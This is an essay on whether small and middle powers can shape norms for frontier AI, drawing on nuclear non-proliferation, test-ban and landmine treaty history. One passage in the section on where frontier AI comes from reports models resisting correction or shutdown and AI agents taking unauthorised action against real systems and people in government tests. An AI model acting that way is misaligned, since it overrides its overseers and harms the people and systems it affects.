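# Can Small and Middle Powers Shape International Norms on Advanced AI?

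## What small and middle powers are, and how an international norm works

An international norm is a shared standard of how states, or the companies inside them, should behave, whether or not it is written into law. The ban on chemical weapons is one example. Since the 1950s, states without great military strength have started several norms on weapons. Some changed how even the largest militaries behaved, while others bound only states that had little to give up. In the 2020s, smaller states have tried to do the same for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which companies in the United States and China dominate. Whether they can shape norms for a technology they mostly do not make depends on what power they have and how norms become established.

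### Great, middle and small powers

The great powers are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, Russia (earlier the Soviet Union), China, Britain and France. Each can veto the Council's decisions and has nuclear weapons. A middle power cannot impose rules alone, but it has enough wealth, market size, expertise or diplomatic standing to lead other states. A small power relies mainly on its vote, its diplomacy and its membership of groups.

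Scholars have never agreed on which states are middle powers. According to *Is anyone a middle power?* (Robertson and Carr, 2023), Canadian officials put the term forward in the 1940s, during the negotiations that created the United Nations. Canada and Australia wanted a recognised role in keeping the peace and seats on the Security Council. They did not get the seats, but the term stayed in use. Scholars have since defined middle powers by their role in international bodies, their rank in wealth and arms, their behaviour, or what they call themselves. Even rank, which sounds the most objective, matches the term's use poorly. Canada and Australia usually come between 8th and 15th in such lists, far from the middle of 195 states, and Iran, which had the 18th largest economy in 2022, is rarely called a middle power. After examining six supposed middle powers, from Canada to Indonesia, Robertson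 and Carr concluded that scholars should retire the concept.

*Rethinking 'middle powers' as a category of practice* (de Bhal, 2023) argues that the behavioural definition does no better. It defines middle powers as states that work through multilateral institutions, specialise in diplomatic niches and use soft power, but it is hard to think of a state that does not. De Bhal argues that governments use the term to set themselves apart from small states when they have no prospect of becoming great powers. These criticisms seriously weaken "middle power" as a theory of how certain states behave, but they matter much less when the term simply describes a state's position on a particular issue.

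"Small state" is no easier to define. Long finds in *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship* that half a century of debate has produced more fragmentation than consensus. The political scientist Matthias Maass says in a NOVAsia interview, *The strong do what they can and the weak suffer*, that nobody can define the term and that population remains the most common measure. Small states are clearly numerous, however. Singapore, Barbados and Cabo Verde founded the Forum of Small States at the UN in 1992, and it now has 108 members, according to *Small States* by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That is more than half of the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote.

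For AI, the most useful definition of a middle power is based on its position in the AI industry. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026), a study of these jurisdictions' own AI rules, counts a jurisdiction as an AI middle power if it hosts no frontier developer (a company that trains models at the leading edge) and its market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how others deploy those models. The study takes its threshold for a leading-edge model from a Californian law, which sets it at more than 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but according to published estimates neither company has crossed that threshold.

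Britain and France therefore fall into different categories depending on the subject. In the history of nuclear weapons they are great powers, with arsenals to protect and Security Council vetoes. On AI they are middle powers, alongside Kenya, Brazil and Singapore. Singapore, a founder of the small states' forum, moves up from small power to middle power on AI. The boundaries between categories are debatable. For example, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company, and the British government cannot count on having the control over it that the US government has.

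### Where frontier AI comes from, and what the rules would prevent

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American companies make the most powerful ones, and the United States and China hold a large share of the top researchers, computing power and investment (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Everyone else depends on access that others can withdraw. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of its Mythos and Fable models, though it later lifted the order. The harms from these models also cross borders. Schwab and colleagues name three that ordinary, single-purpose software does not pose: substantial help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the ability to mount cyberattacks, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. Testers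 have already observed the third. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported nineteen cases across ten test runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people. A model acquires such abilities in training and passes them on to every product built on it, so a government that regulates only the products intervenes only after the abilities exist.

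### How a treaty binds, and whom

A treaty is the strongest form a norm can take, though it often binds fewer states than it appears to. States negotiate a text and then adopt it, which settles the wording but does not bind anyone. The voting rule for adoption matters a great deal to small states. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs treaties, an international conference adopts a text by two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Some disarmament bodies instead require consensus, so any single participant can block a decision. States that expect a block can leave and negotiate with other willing states outside the established forum, in what is called a stand-alone process.

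Signature comes next, and it usually does not make a state a party. A signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join, but it takes on the treaty's positive duties only by ratifying. To ratify, it gets whatever approval its constitution requires, then deposits a formal document with the treaty's custodian, often the UN Secretary-General. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) notes that there is generally no deadline for ratification, so a government can get credit for signing without ever ratifying. A state that did not sign can accede, which has the same legal effect as signing and ratifying but takes one step.

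The treaty then enters into force once it meets conditions that its drafters chose. The statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty ratifications, and a 1967 protocol on refugees needed six accessions. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires every state on a named list to ratify, so one holdout can keep it from taking effect. Once a treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith, but it does not bind other states. A rule can bind those states without their consent only if it becomes customary law, which happens when states in general follow it and accept it as law. Even then, a state that objected from the start can usually claim an exemption.

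Parties can also leave a treaty. Most arms treaties have a withdrawal clause. If a treaty has none, a state that wants to leave must show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

A political declaration skips nearly all of these steps. Governments announce what they intend, no parliament has to ratify it, and departing from it is not a legal breach. A document's title does not determine whether it is binding, since even an exchange of letters can be a treaty. The test in the United Nations handbook is whether the parties clearly mean to bind themselves under international law or are making "mere political commitments". Drafters often choose the word "declaration" to signal the weaker intention, as the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) explains of human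 rights texts. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the same guide cites as an exception, began without binding force, but its provisions gained it as custom over the following decades.

### How norms spread

Law cannot explain why a state would accept a rule that puts it at a disadvantage. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) gives the standard explanation, which describes a norm's life cycle in three stages.

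In the first stage, emergence, a few committed people and organisations try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink call them norm entrepreneurs. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped to found what became the Red Cross and to bring about the first Geneva Convention, which protected the wounded and those who treated them. Norm entrepreneurs need a platform, either their own organisation or an existing one such as the UN, and some states to take up the cause.

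If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a second stage, the cascade, begins. Governments then adopt the norm without much pressure at home, because other states praise those that join and shame those that do not, and because leaders want their country to look legitimate and to belong. Women's suffrage spread faster in this way. Twenty countries had adopted it by 1930, 82 years after the first American women's rights convention, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

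In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm. Few governments today, for example, debate whether slavery is useful. Most norms never reach this stage, and many do not reach the tipping point. According to the evidence Finnemore and Sikkink review, the norms that spread best are clear and specific, and protect innocent people from bodily harm where the causal chain from the act to the victim is short.

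Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of the world's states have adopted them. They call this hypothesis tentative and concede that nobody can yet predict when or why a norm will tip. They also propose using a treaty's entry into force as a proxy for critical mass. That seems too generous, because a treaty's drafters choose how many states must join before it takes effect, and some have chosen six.

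Finnemore and Sikkink's other condition, which matters more for AI, is that some critical states must agree to a norm before it cascades, though they do not think all of them must. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. A country that neither made nor used landmines, for example, was not critical to banning them. The United States and China are critical to almost any norm on frontier AI, and they are the only obvious critical states. Two-thirds of the General Assembly could endorse a rule without including either.

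### The realist objection

Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and security, doubt that the life cycle explains much. They think strong states keep a rule only while it suits them, and that a treaty mostly records what those states were willing to do anyway. The classic text is Thucydides' account of Athenian envoys telling the small island of Melos that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". Milder versions of this view are common among scholars who are not realists. Long (2017), in *Small States, Great Power?*, describes the conventional wisdom that small states are unlikely to achieve much of significance when a great power opposes them.

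The analyst Anton Leicht argues that international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative, so other states should concentrate on how people use AI models inside their borders. Schwab and colleagues treat this as the sceptical argument to answer.

The best-known recent reply is *'The Old Order is Not Coming Back'* (Carney, 2026), a speech that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, gave at Davos in January 2026. Carney accepted that great-power politics had lost its restraints but insisted that middle powers "aren't powerless". He said Thucydides' maxim tempts weaker states to go along in the hope that compliance will keep them safe, and that it will not. His argument gives middle powers a reason to try, but it is not evidence that they succeed, and as Canada's prime minister he has a stake in hoping that they do.

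Realism can be tested. If it is right, states will obey rules that require little sacrifice, and powerful states that reject a rule will behave as if it did not exist. If Finnemore and Sikkink are right, some of those powerful states will change their behavior without ever joining, because of stigma, meaning the political and reputational damage from using or making something widely regarded as unacceptable.

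### Four tests, and the hollow treaty

A count of ratifications cannot settle that argument. Four questions together come closer: whether many states adopted the rule, whether they obeyed it, whether states that never joined changed their behaviour, and whether the harm fell.

In a hypothetical case, five states make a drone that hunts the crews of small boats. It kills 1,000 people a year, and the two largest makers are responsible for 900 of those deaths. Then 120 states ratify a ban, including the three smaller makers, which scrap their drones. The two largest makers do not join and carry on as before.

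| Test | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Did many states adopt the rule? | 120 ratified, well over half the world's states | Pass |
| Did members obey it? | All of them did, but 117 never had the drone | Pass, at little cost |
| Did outsiders change their behaviour? | The two largest makers build and use it as before | Fail |
| Did the harm fall? | Deaths went from 1,000 a year to 900 | Slightly |

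This is a hollow treaty. It is in force, but it does not change the forbidden conduct in the states where most of that conduct takes place. Its supporters could truthfully say that it has 120 members and perfect compliance.

Now suppose that one of the two large makers, responsible for 450 deaths a year, still refuses to join but stops using the drone because allied navies will no longer sail alongside it. Deaths fall to 450 a year. The treaty is no longer hollow even though its membership hasn't changed, and the realist has to explain why.

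Real cases are harder to judge. The score for obedience depends on verification, the means by which others can check that a state is keeping the rule, and some treaties have almost none. Outsiders may also change course for reasons unrelated to the norm. A navy might drop the drone because a cheaper weapon became available. Timing and officials' statements can help show whether the norm was the reason. When the United States explained why it felt it had to keep landmines in South Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took the explanation as a sign of a norm, since without one there would have been nothing to justify. They treated it as evidence that the norm existed, but left open whether anyone's conduct had changed.

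## 1958 to 1996: Nuclear rules that smaller states proposed and great powers adopted

States without nuclear weapons contributed a good deal to three of the main nuclear rules, although realists would expect small states to have less say over nuclear weapons than over almost anything else. Ireland proposed a rule to stop the weapons spreading, Mexico led the effort to keep them out of Latin America, and Sweden and Australia did much of the work on a ban on test explosions. All five great powers eventually signed agreements on all three. The question is whether the smaller states changed anything, or only proposed what the great powers were going to do anyway.

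### Ireland's campaign, 1958 to 1961

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, and France was about to become the fourth. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, thought each new nuclear state would make nuclear war more likely. Disarmament talks had stalled, so he proposed a smaller step in which states with nuclear weapons would not give them to others, and states without them would not make them. On 17 October he submitted a draft resolution to the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament (Aiken, 1958).

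The US State Department thought the idea "potentially dangerous" and gave six reasons to oppose it, according to *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*, a report on declassified American papers. The main difficulty was that Aiken's rule seemed to forbid sharing nuclear weapons with NATO allies, which Washington wanted to do to reassure them after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. According to the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll in the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, Aiken withdrew his draft and asked for a vote on a single paragraph, which said that more nuclear states would endanger peace and make disarmament harder. It passed on 31 October by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions. The Soviet bloc voted for it and Western-aligned states abstained.

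Aiken raised the issue again every year. Opposition politicians at home complained that "a tiny country" should leave such matters to the great powers. The Assembly passed an Irish resolution in 1959 and another in 1960, but the second asked only for voluntary, temporary restraint until states could negotiate a permanent agreement. Aiken concentrated on the Americans because he thought only they could persuade the NATO allies, but he made little progress with them until John F. Kennedy became president in 1961.

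The Irish also adjusted their text so that both blocs could accept it. The confidential *Report from Seán Ronan to Con Cremin* (1961), written by one of the Irish delegates, describes how. They showed the draft to American, British, French, Polish and Soviet diplomats, among others, before the Assembly met. They moved the mention of inspection from the operative paragraph to the preamble to please Moscow. To satisfy Washington, they asked nuclear states not to give up "control" of their weapons. This wording still allowed the United States to station weapons on an ally's soil as long as it kept control of them.

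A rival resolution shows how much that wording mattered. Sweden and seven other states asked the Secretary-General to find out on what terms countries might refuse to host another state's nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and nine others voted against it in committee. The full Assembly still adopted it on 4 December 1961, by 58 votes to 10 with 23 abstentions, but without the support of the states whose weapons it concerned. The Irish resolution, which now called for a binding international agreement, passed unopposed the same day.

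The Irish delegation partly engineered that unanimity. A junior member of the delegation recalled in The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament* that a unanimous resolution, unlike one adopted by consensus, leaves no room for reservations. But the day after the resolution was adopted, Ronan reported that France had intended to abstain. The Irish persuaded the French to accept adoption by acclamation, so that nobody had to vote.

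### What the superpowers wrote and what the others won

The treaty took almost seven more years. The negotiations took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union had set up and chaired together. According to the U.S. State Department's official history, the committee also had eight non-aligned members, including Mexico, Sweden and India. France refused to take its seat. Ireland was not a member, and Aiken was content to leave the details to the nuclear powers.

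Before the superpowers could agree, the United States had to give up the Multilateral Force, a plan for a nuclear fleet with crews from several NATO countries. Soviet leaders feared it would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. The plan was close to collapse by August 1965, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), and the superpowers began to submit draft treaties. China had tested its first bomb in October 1964, and American officials worried that India and Japan might follow.

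The superpowers wrote the core of the treaty in private. Article I forbids nuclear states to transfer nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids other states to receive or make them. This is almost the same bargain that Aiken had proposed. On 24 August 1967 the two governments tabled identical drafts with the article on inspections left blank. They added that article in January 1968, after Moscow accepted an American text that let Western Europe's inspection body share the work.

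The treaty suited the superpowers because it let them keep all their nuclear weapons and made it harder for anyone else to get one. The Soviet Union at first mainly wanted to restrain West Germany, though American analysts thought its interest had broadened by 1968. The United States also had India and Israel in mind. Selezneva (2025), in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, points out that both superpowers had avoided giving the weapons away since the start of the nuclear age, but finds that this policy was breaking down by the late 1950s. Moscow had promised to help China get the bomb, and Washington was looking at ways to share weapons with its allies. Aiken was therefore pressing the superpowers to keep to a rule that both were moving away from.

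States still dispute the treaty's wording on control. In 2015 Russia accused the United States and its allies of breaking both articles through NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements (Alberque, 2017).

The August 1967 draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty mentioned disarmament only in its preamble. States without nuclear weapons would give up the option for good, while states with them promised almost nothing. American officials knew this was a problem. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) quotes one official who wrote of the non-nuclear states' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". On 19 September 1967, Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, proposed a separate article on disarmament.

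The American delegation would have preferred a stronger preamble to the article Mexico proposed. It particularly disliked the phrase "all speed", because other states could later use it to accuse the nuclear powers of breaking their word. The Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, was less concerned. He said the two sides would be "negotiating here for many years" anyway, so an article saying so would do no harm. The Americans accepted an article because they needed votes in the General Assembly, and the two delegations then cut parts of Mexico's text. In February 1968 Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, complained that they had cut too much, and she got some of it restored.

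| | Mexico's draft, September 1967 | Article VI, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must negotiate | The nuclear states | All parties |
| How fast | "With all speed and perseverance" | An end to the arms race "at an early date" (Sweden's addition) |
| On what | A full test ban, an end to production, the liquidation of stockpiles, the elimination of weapons and delivery systems | "Effective measures" on the arms race and on nuclear disarmament (Sweden restored "nuclear") |
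| Test ban | In the article | In the preamble only |

Article VI kept only a duty to negotiate in good faith, with no deadline and no list of steps. Roshchin agreed to it because he expected it to require nothing in practice, and for most of the next two decades he was right, as the superpowers' arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. The arsenals have since shrunk by about 85 per cent from Cold War levels, by Burr's figures, but the cuts came with the end of the Cold War, and Article VI probably had little to do with them.

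The non-nuclear states also won other concessions. The treaty protects their right to civilian nuclear technology and their right to set up regional zones without nuclear weapons. It provides for review conferences, which Japan, Italy, Sweden and Romania had wanted so they could check on the nuclear powers. Italy and West Germany got an initial term of 25 years, although Washington had wanted no time limit. But the superpowers refused to accept a "duty" to share technology, and they could not agree on a promise never to use nuclear weapons against states that had none. A Soviet diplomat explained that Moscow would not make that promise to West Germany while American nuclear weapons were stationed there.

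The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and it opened for signature on 1 July. In 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely without a vote, as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011) records. After that, they could no longer threaten not to renew it. They still have the review conferences, but these have achieved little lately. The 2026 conference ended in deadlock over Iran, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each broke down over a single regional dispute. Frustration with Article VI helped produce the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

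About 190 states are parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most have obeyed it, though North Korea left and built a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. It is harder to say whether the treaty reduced the harm. In the mid-1960s American intelligence thought as many as fifteen countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons. Only five have done so since the treaty opened, and one of them, South Africa, gave its weapons up. The National Security Archive sets out two views of the treaty's effect. The Norwegian analysts Maerli and Lodgaard think there would be many more nuclear states without it, while the political scientist Etel Solingen gives more weight to leaders' need to survive politically at home.

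In 1968 Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, did not want to give up the nuclear option for 25 years, and officials at the country's atomic energy commission were confident that they could build a weapon at short notice. Australia signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but ratified it only in 1973, after an election had brought the Labor Party to power. The treaty gave the new government a way to commit its successors to not building nuclear weapons.

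### Mexico and the Latin American zone

While Mexico was bargaining in Geneva, it was also leading negotiations on a Latin American treaty. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had shown Latin Americans that a nuclear war could start in their region without their having any say. Soviet war plans even targeted some Mexican cities, to block help from reaching the United States, according to Rodriguez's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968*. From March 1965 to January 1967, the region's governments negotiated in Tlatelolco, a district of Mexico City, under the Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in February 1967, bars members from acquiring nuclear weapons or letting anyone else store or deploy them on their territory. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checks that they comply.

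Some negotiators wanted the treaty to take effect only after every state in the region and every relevant outsider had joined. The final text kept that condition but let any government waive it for itself. Willing states could therefore apply the treaty at once, while Argentina and Brazil, which both had nuclear programmes, stayed outside until 1994 and Cuba until 2002.

A zone like this is of limited use if the nuclear powers ignore it. The Latin Americans therefore added two protocols, short separate treaties that outside countries could join without becoming members of the zone. Protocol I is for countries with territories in the region: Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States. Protocol II is for the nuclear states, which promise to respect the zone and "not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons" against its members, as summarised by NTI, a foundation that works on nuclear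 risks. The superpowers had failed to agree on a worldwide version of that promise.

All five nuclear states ratified Protocol II, Britain in 1969, the United States in 1971 and the last of them only in 1979, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol II to the Convention for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. In February 1968, US Secretary of State Dean Rusk had advised President Johnson to sign, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, while Washington was collecting votes for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Signing required little of the United States, since it read the protocol as letting its nuclear-armed ships and aircraft pass through the zone.

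The Soviet Union objected to that reading and stayed out. García Robles advised his government not to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 unless Moscow signed Protocol II. If he meant this as leverage, it failed, since Mexico signed the treaty in July 1968 and Moscow did not sign the protocol for another ten years. France and China joined Protocol II in 1974, although both were still refusing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China gave up little by joining, because it had pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. But the Soviet Union was now the only nuclear power outside the protocol, and the General Assembly asked it to sign year after year. Moscow signed in 1978. The sequence looks like Finnemore and Sikkink's cascade, in which states join because their peers have, though the dates alone do not prove that this was the reason.

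In 2003 the British government admitted that some of the ships it sent to the Falklands War in 1982 had carried nuclear depth charges. It insisted that they had stayed out of territorial waters around the islands, so Britain had not broken its promise under the treaty. Outsiders could not have checked this at the time, but the defence suggests that the British thought complying with the treaty mattered.

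Other regions copied the model: the South Pacific in 1985, Southeast Asia in 1995, Africa in 1996 and Central Asia in 2006. More than a hundred states now belong to such zones. The United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties* sets out each treaty's protocols for the nuclear states. Getting those states to sign has been harder. The United States has ratified only the Latin American protocols. None of the five nuclear states signed the Southeast Asian protocol in its first thirty years, largely because the zone includes waters far out to sea that their submarines and warships use.

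### The science behind the test ban

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but kept testing underground. One obstacle to a complete ban was verification. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so a government that did not want a ban could always say that cheating would go unnoticed.

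Smaller states took up this problem. The seismologist Rodolfo Console recounts in *The GSE Story* that a 1969 study for SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, suggested that 50 to 100 good seismic stations around the world could be enough. Government experts from Canada, Japan and Sweden met in Tokyo in June 1972 and later in Canada, according to the records of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, which had replaced the eighteen-nation committee. In 1976 Sweden formally proposed a standing group of scientific experts, and the conference set it up on 22 July. Frode Ringdal, of the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR, was the group's scientific secretary throughout its twenty years.

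The experts' method relies on rock moving differently in earthquakes and explosions. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so much of the shaking is sideways. An explosion pushes outward in every direction at once. Seismometers first pick up fast compression waves, called P waves, and then slower sideways waves and waves that roll along the surface. Explosions produce strong P waves but comparatively weak sideways and surface waves. If an event has a magnitude of 5 measured from its P waves and close to 5 measured from its surface waves, it was probably an earthquake. If the surface-wave magnitude is 4 or lower, an explosion is much more likely, since one step down the scale means waves ten times smaller.

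Analysts can also tell an explosion from an earthquake by the first jolt. An explosion pushes the ground away from the source at every station, while an earthquake pushes it away at some and pulls it closer at others. Arrival times at several stations give the location and depth, and anything much deeper than ten kilometres must be natural because nobody can dig a test shaft that far down. Analysts can't tell a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one using these seismic measurements, so other stations sample the air for radioactive gases that leak from a nuclear test.

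A tester can muffle the seismic signal by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, and very small explosions may go undetected. Still, the network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which was probably smaller than a thousand tonnes of TNT. That year Ola Dahlman, a Swedish seismologist who had chaired the expert group, wrote that the system was close to completion, with more than 300 stations in some 90 countries. He called it the most extensive verification system ever created (Dahlman 2006, in *The CTBT*).

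The group was useful because its members started work "long before negotiations began" (Dahlman 2013, *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*), when neither superpower had to commit itself to anything. By the time diplomats began writing a treaty, scientists from both blocs had spent years exchanging data and testing a network together. Diplomats still had to bargain hard over verification, but no one could plausibly call it impossible.

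### Australia's vote and the 44-state clause

Negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in Geneva in January 1994. They sped up after the 1995 conference that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons. As part of the 1995 deal, the treaty's parties called for a test ban by the end of 1996. France and China each insisted on a last series of tests before a ban.

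By August 1996 there was a text that nearly everyone could accept, but India rejected it because it wanted the nuclear powers to commit themselves to a timetable for disarmament. The forum, by then called the Conference on Disarmament, worked by consensus, so India's refusal blocked the text there. Australia took the same text to the General Assembly, where states vote, and on 10 September the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions. President Clinton signed it two weeks later, using the pen with which Kennedy had signed the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

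Australia's move got round India's objection to adopting the text, but the treaty itself gives each of 44 named states a veto, because the ban takes effect only when all of them have ratified. All 44 took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia were among those that wanted the list, so that they would not be bound while a potential rival stayed free to test. The clause has no waiver like the one that let the Latin American zone start without Brazil.

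Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in October 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying that it was only matching the American position and would not test unless the United States did. Smaller states keep joining. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported in August that Tonga's ratification had completed the Pacific region. Tonga is not one of the 44, so its ratification brought the treaty no closer to taking effect.

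### Why the testing stopped anyway

States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. Although the treaty is not in force, they have carried out only ten since the Assembly's vote, counting explosions set off together as one test: two by India and two by Pakistan in 1998, and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017.

Restraint on nuclear testing owes only a little to law and more to self-interest. After the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, any American president could have ended the duties that came with signing it by declaring that the United States would not join, but none did. The United States also has reason to avoid a general return to testing. It has carried out over a thousand tests and China about 45, so Chinese weapon designers would learn far more from new tests than American ones would. The established nuclear powers can also maintain their existing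 weapons with computer models and laboratory experiments.

India and Pakistan are harder to explain that way. They have tested very little, so they have more to learn from further tests, and they never signed the treaty. Yet both announced a halt soon after their 1998 tests, which had brought sanctions and near-universal condemnation, and both have kept to it. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to sell India reactors and fuel, partly because it promised not to resume testing. Other states' penalties for testing and rewards for restraint are at least part of the reason these two non-signatories stopped.

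The norm is now under more strain than at any time since 1998. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in August 2026 that one test could set off "reciprocal tests and an arms race". The monitoring network is short of money and cannot detect very small explosions, so it cannot settle accusations about them. But the governments' responses are some evidence for the norm. The United States presented testing as a response to other countries' tests, and Russia and China denied the accusations. Neither side would have bothered if testing were still routine, as it was in 1980.

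### Did the great powers want these rules anyway?

Much of this history supports the realist view, because the great powers' interests explain almost all of the limits on these rules. By the time the great powers accepted each rule, they had to give up little. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their arsenals, Protocol II let American ships sail through Latin America's nuclear-free zone, and France and China finished their tests before they signed the test ban. Proposals that would have required more of them mostly failed, including Mexico's list of disarmament steps and a worldwide promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them.

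In 1958, the United States was planning to share nuclear weapons with its allies and worked against the rule proposed by Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister. American policy later changed because of a new president, the Chinese bomb and the gradual abandonment of the Multilateral Force, none of which Ireland caused. Ireland's contribution was to have a text ready. The Soviet Union had backed it from the start, and neither side had much reason to distrust Ireland. Without that text, the superpowers might well have written something like Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty anyway, though perhaps later, after more countries had started building weapons.

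The evidence is better for Article VI because the American cables survive. US negotiators did not want a disarmament article, but they accepted one, and Sweden's changes to it, because they thought they would otherwise lose votes. The smaller states had leverage because a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is worthless unless the countries that might build them sign it. They used that leverage to get a weak promise, which was probably the most they could get.

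The test ban also depended on great-power interests, but those had shifted, and the expert group had helped by removing one of the best excuses for delay. According to the Wilson Center's account, Aiken had believed from early on that only the superpowers could build a global agreement, and had spent four years trying to persuade them that they would both be better off with one.

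## 1992 to 2026: The landmine ban made without the United States, Russia and China

The smaller states behind the nuclear rules needed the superpowers' agreement and weakened their own texts to get it. In the 1990s another group of small and middle powers wrote the ban they wanted on anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them, and left the great powers to decide whether to join. Britain and France joined, but the United States, Russia and China never have. The landmine treaty is therefore a good test of whether a norm can change the conduct of powerful states that reject it.

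### From a campaign to a challenge, 1992 to 1996

A civilian can set off a landmine as easily as a soldier can, and mines can stay live for decades after the army that laid them has left. By 1990 aid workers in Cambodia and Afghanistan were regularly treating civilians who had lost legs to mines. In October 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch, the German aid group Medico International and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The campaign, coordinated by the American activist Jody Williams, asked for a total ban because armies had mostly ignored the 1980 rules on using mines without endangering civilians.

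Those rules belonged to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members now use the same forum to discuss autonomous weapons. Members met in Vienna in late 1995 and in Geneva in early 1996 to tighten the rules on mines. The talks ran by consensus, so the new rules could go no further than the least willing governments would accept. The text they agreed on in May 1996 still let armies use anti-personnel mines, as long as detectors could find them and they either self-destructed after a set time or lay in a marked and guarded field. An army could therefore comply by buying newer mines, and states could put off some of these duties for nine years.

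By then some forty governments said they wanted a ban, and the campaign had been bringing their diplomats together alongside the talks. Canada offered to host a meeting. Fifty states came to Ottawa in October 1996 as participants and 24 as observers, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). They expected to agree on a statement and plan their next steps. On the last day Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to come back in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Axworthy had warned the campaign's leaders and the Red Cross but not Canada's allies, several of whose delegates were furious.

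### Fourteen months outside the UN

The process that followed became the model for later stand-alone ones. A core group of about a dozen governments ran it and shared the work. The group included Canada, Norway, Austria, Belgium, Switzerland, Ireland, Mexico, the Philippines and South Africa. Austria wrote the draft treaty and hosted the first discussion of it in February 1997. Germany held a meeting on verification in April, and Belgium held one in June to settle who would negotiate. Norway hosted the final talks in Oslo in September, chaired by the South African diplomat Jacobus Selebi.

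Governments could choose whether to join the Oslo negotiations, but they first had to endorse a declaration from the Brussels meeting, which committed them to the goal of a full ban on using, making, stockpiling and trading anti-personnel mines. Other states could only observe, so a government that opposed a ban could not negotiate without endorsing a goal it rejected.

No single government admitted to the negotiations could block the treaty, because two-thirds of the delegations could decide any point of substance. The delegates adopted the treaty without a vote, but everyone knew that a lone holdout would be outvoted.

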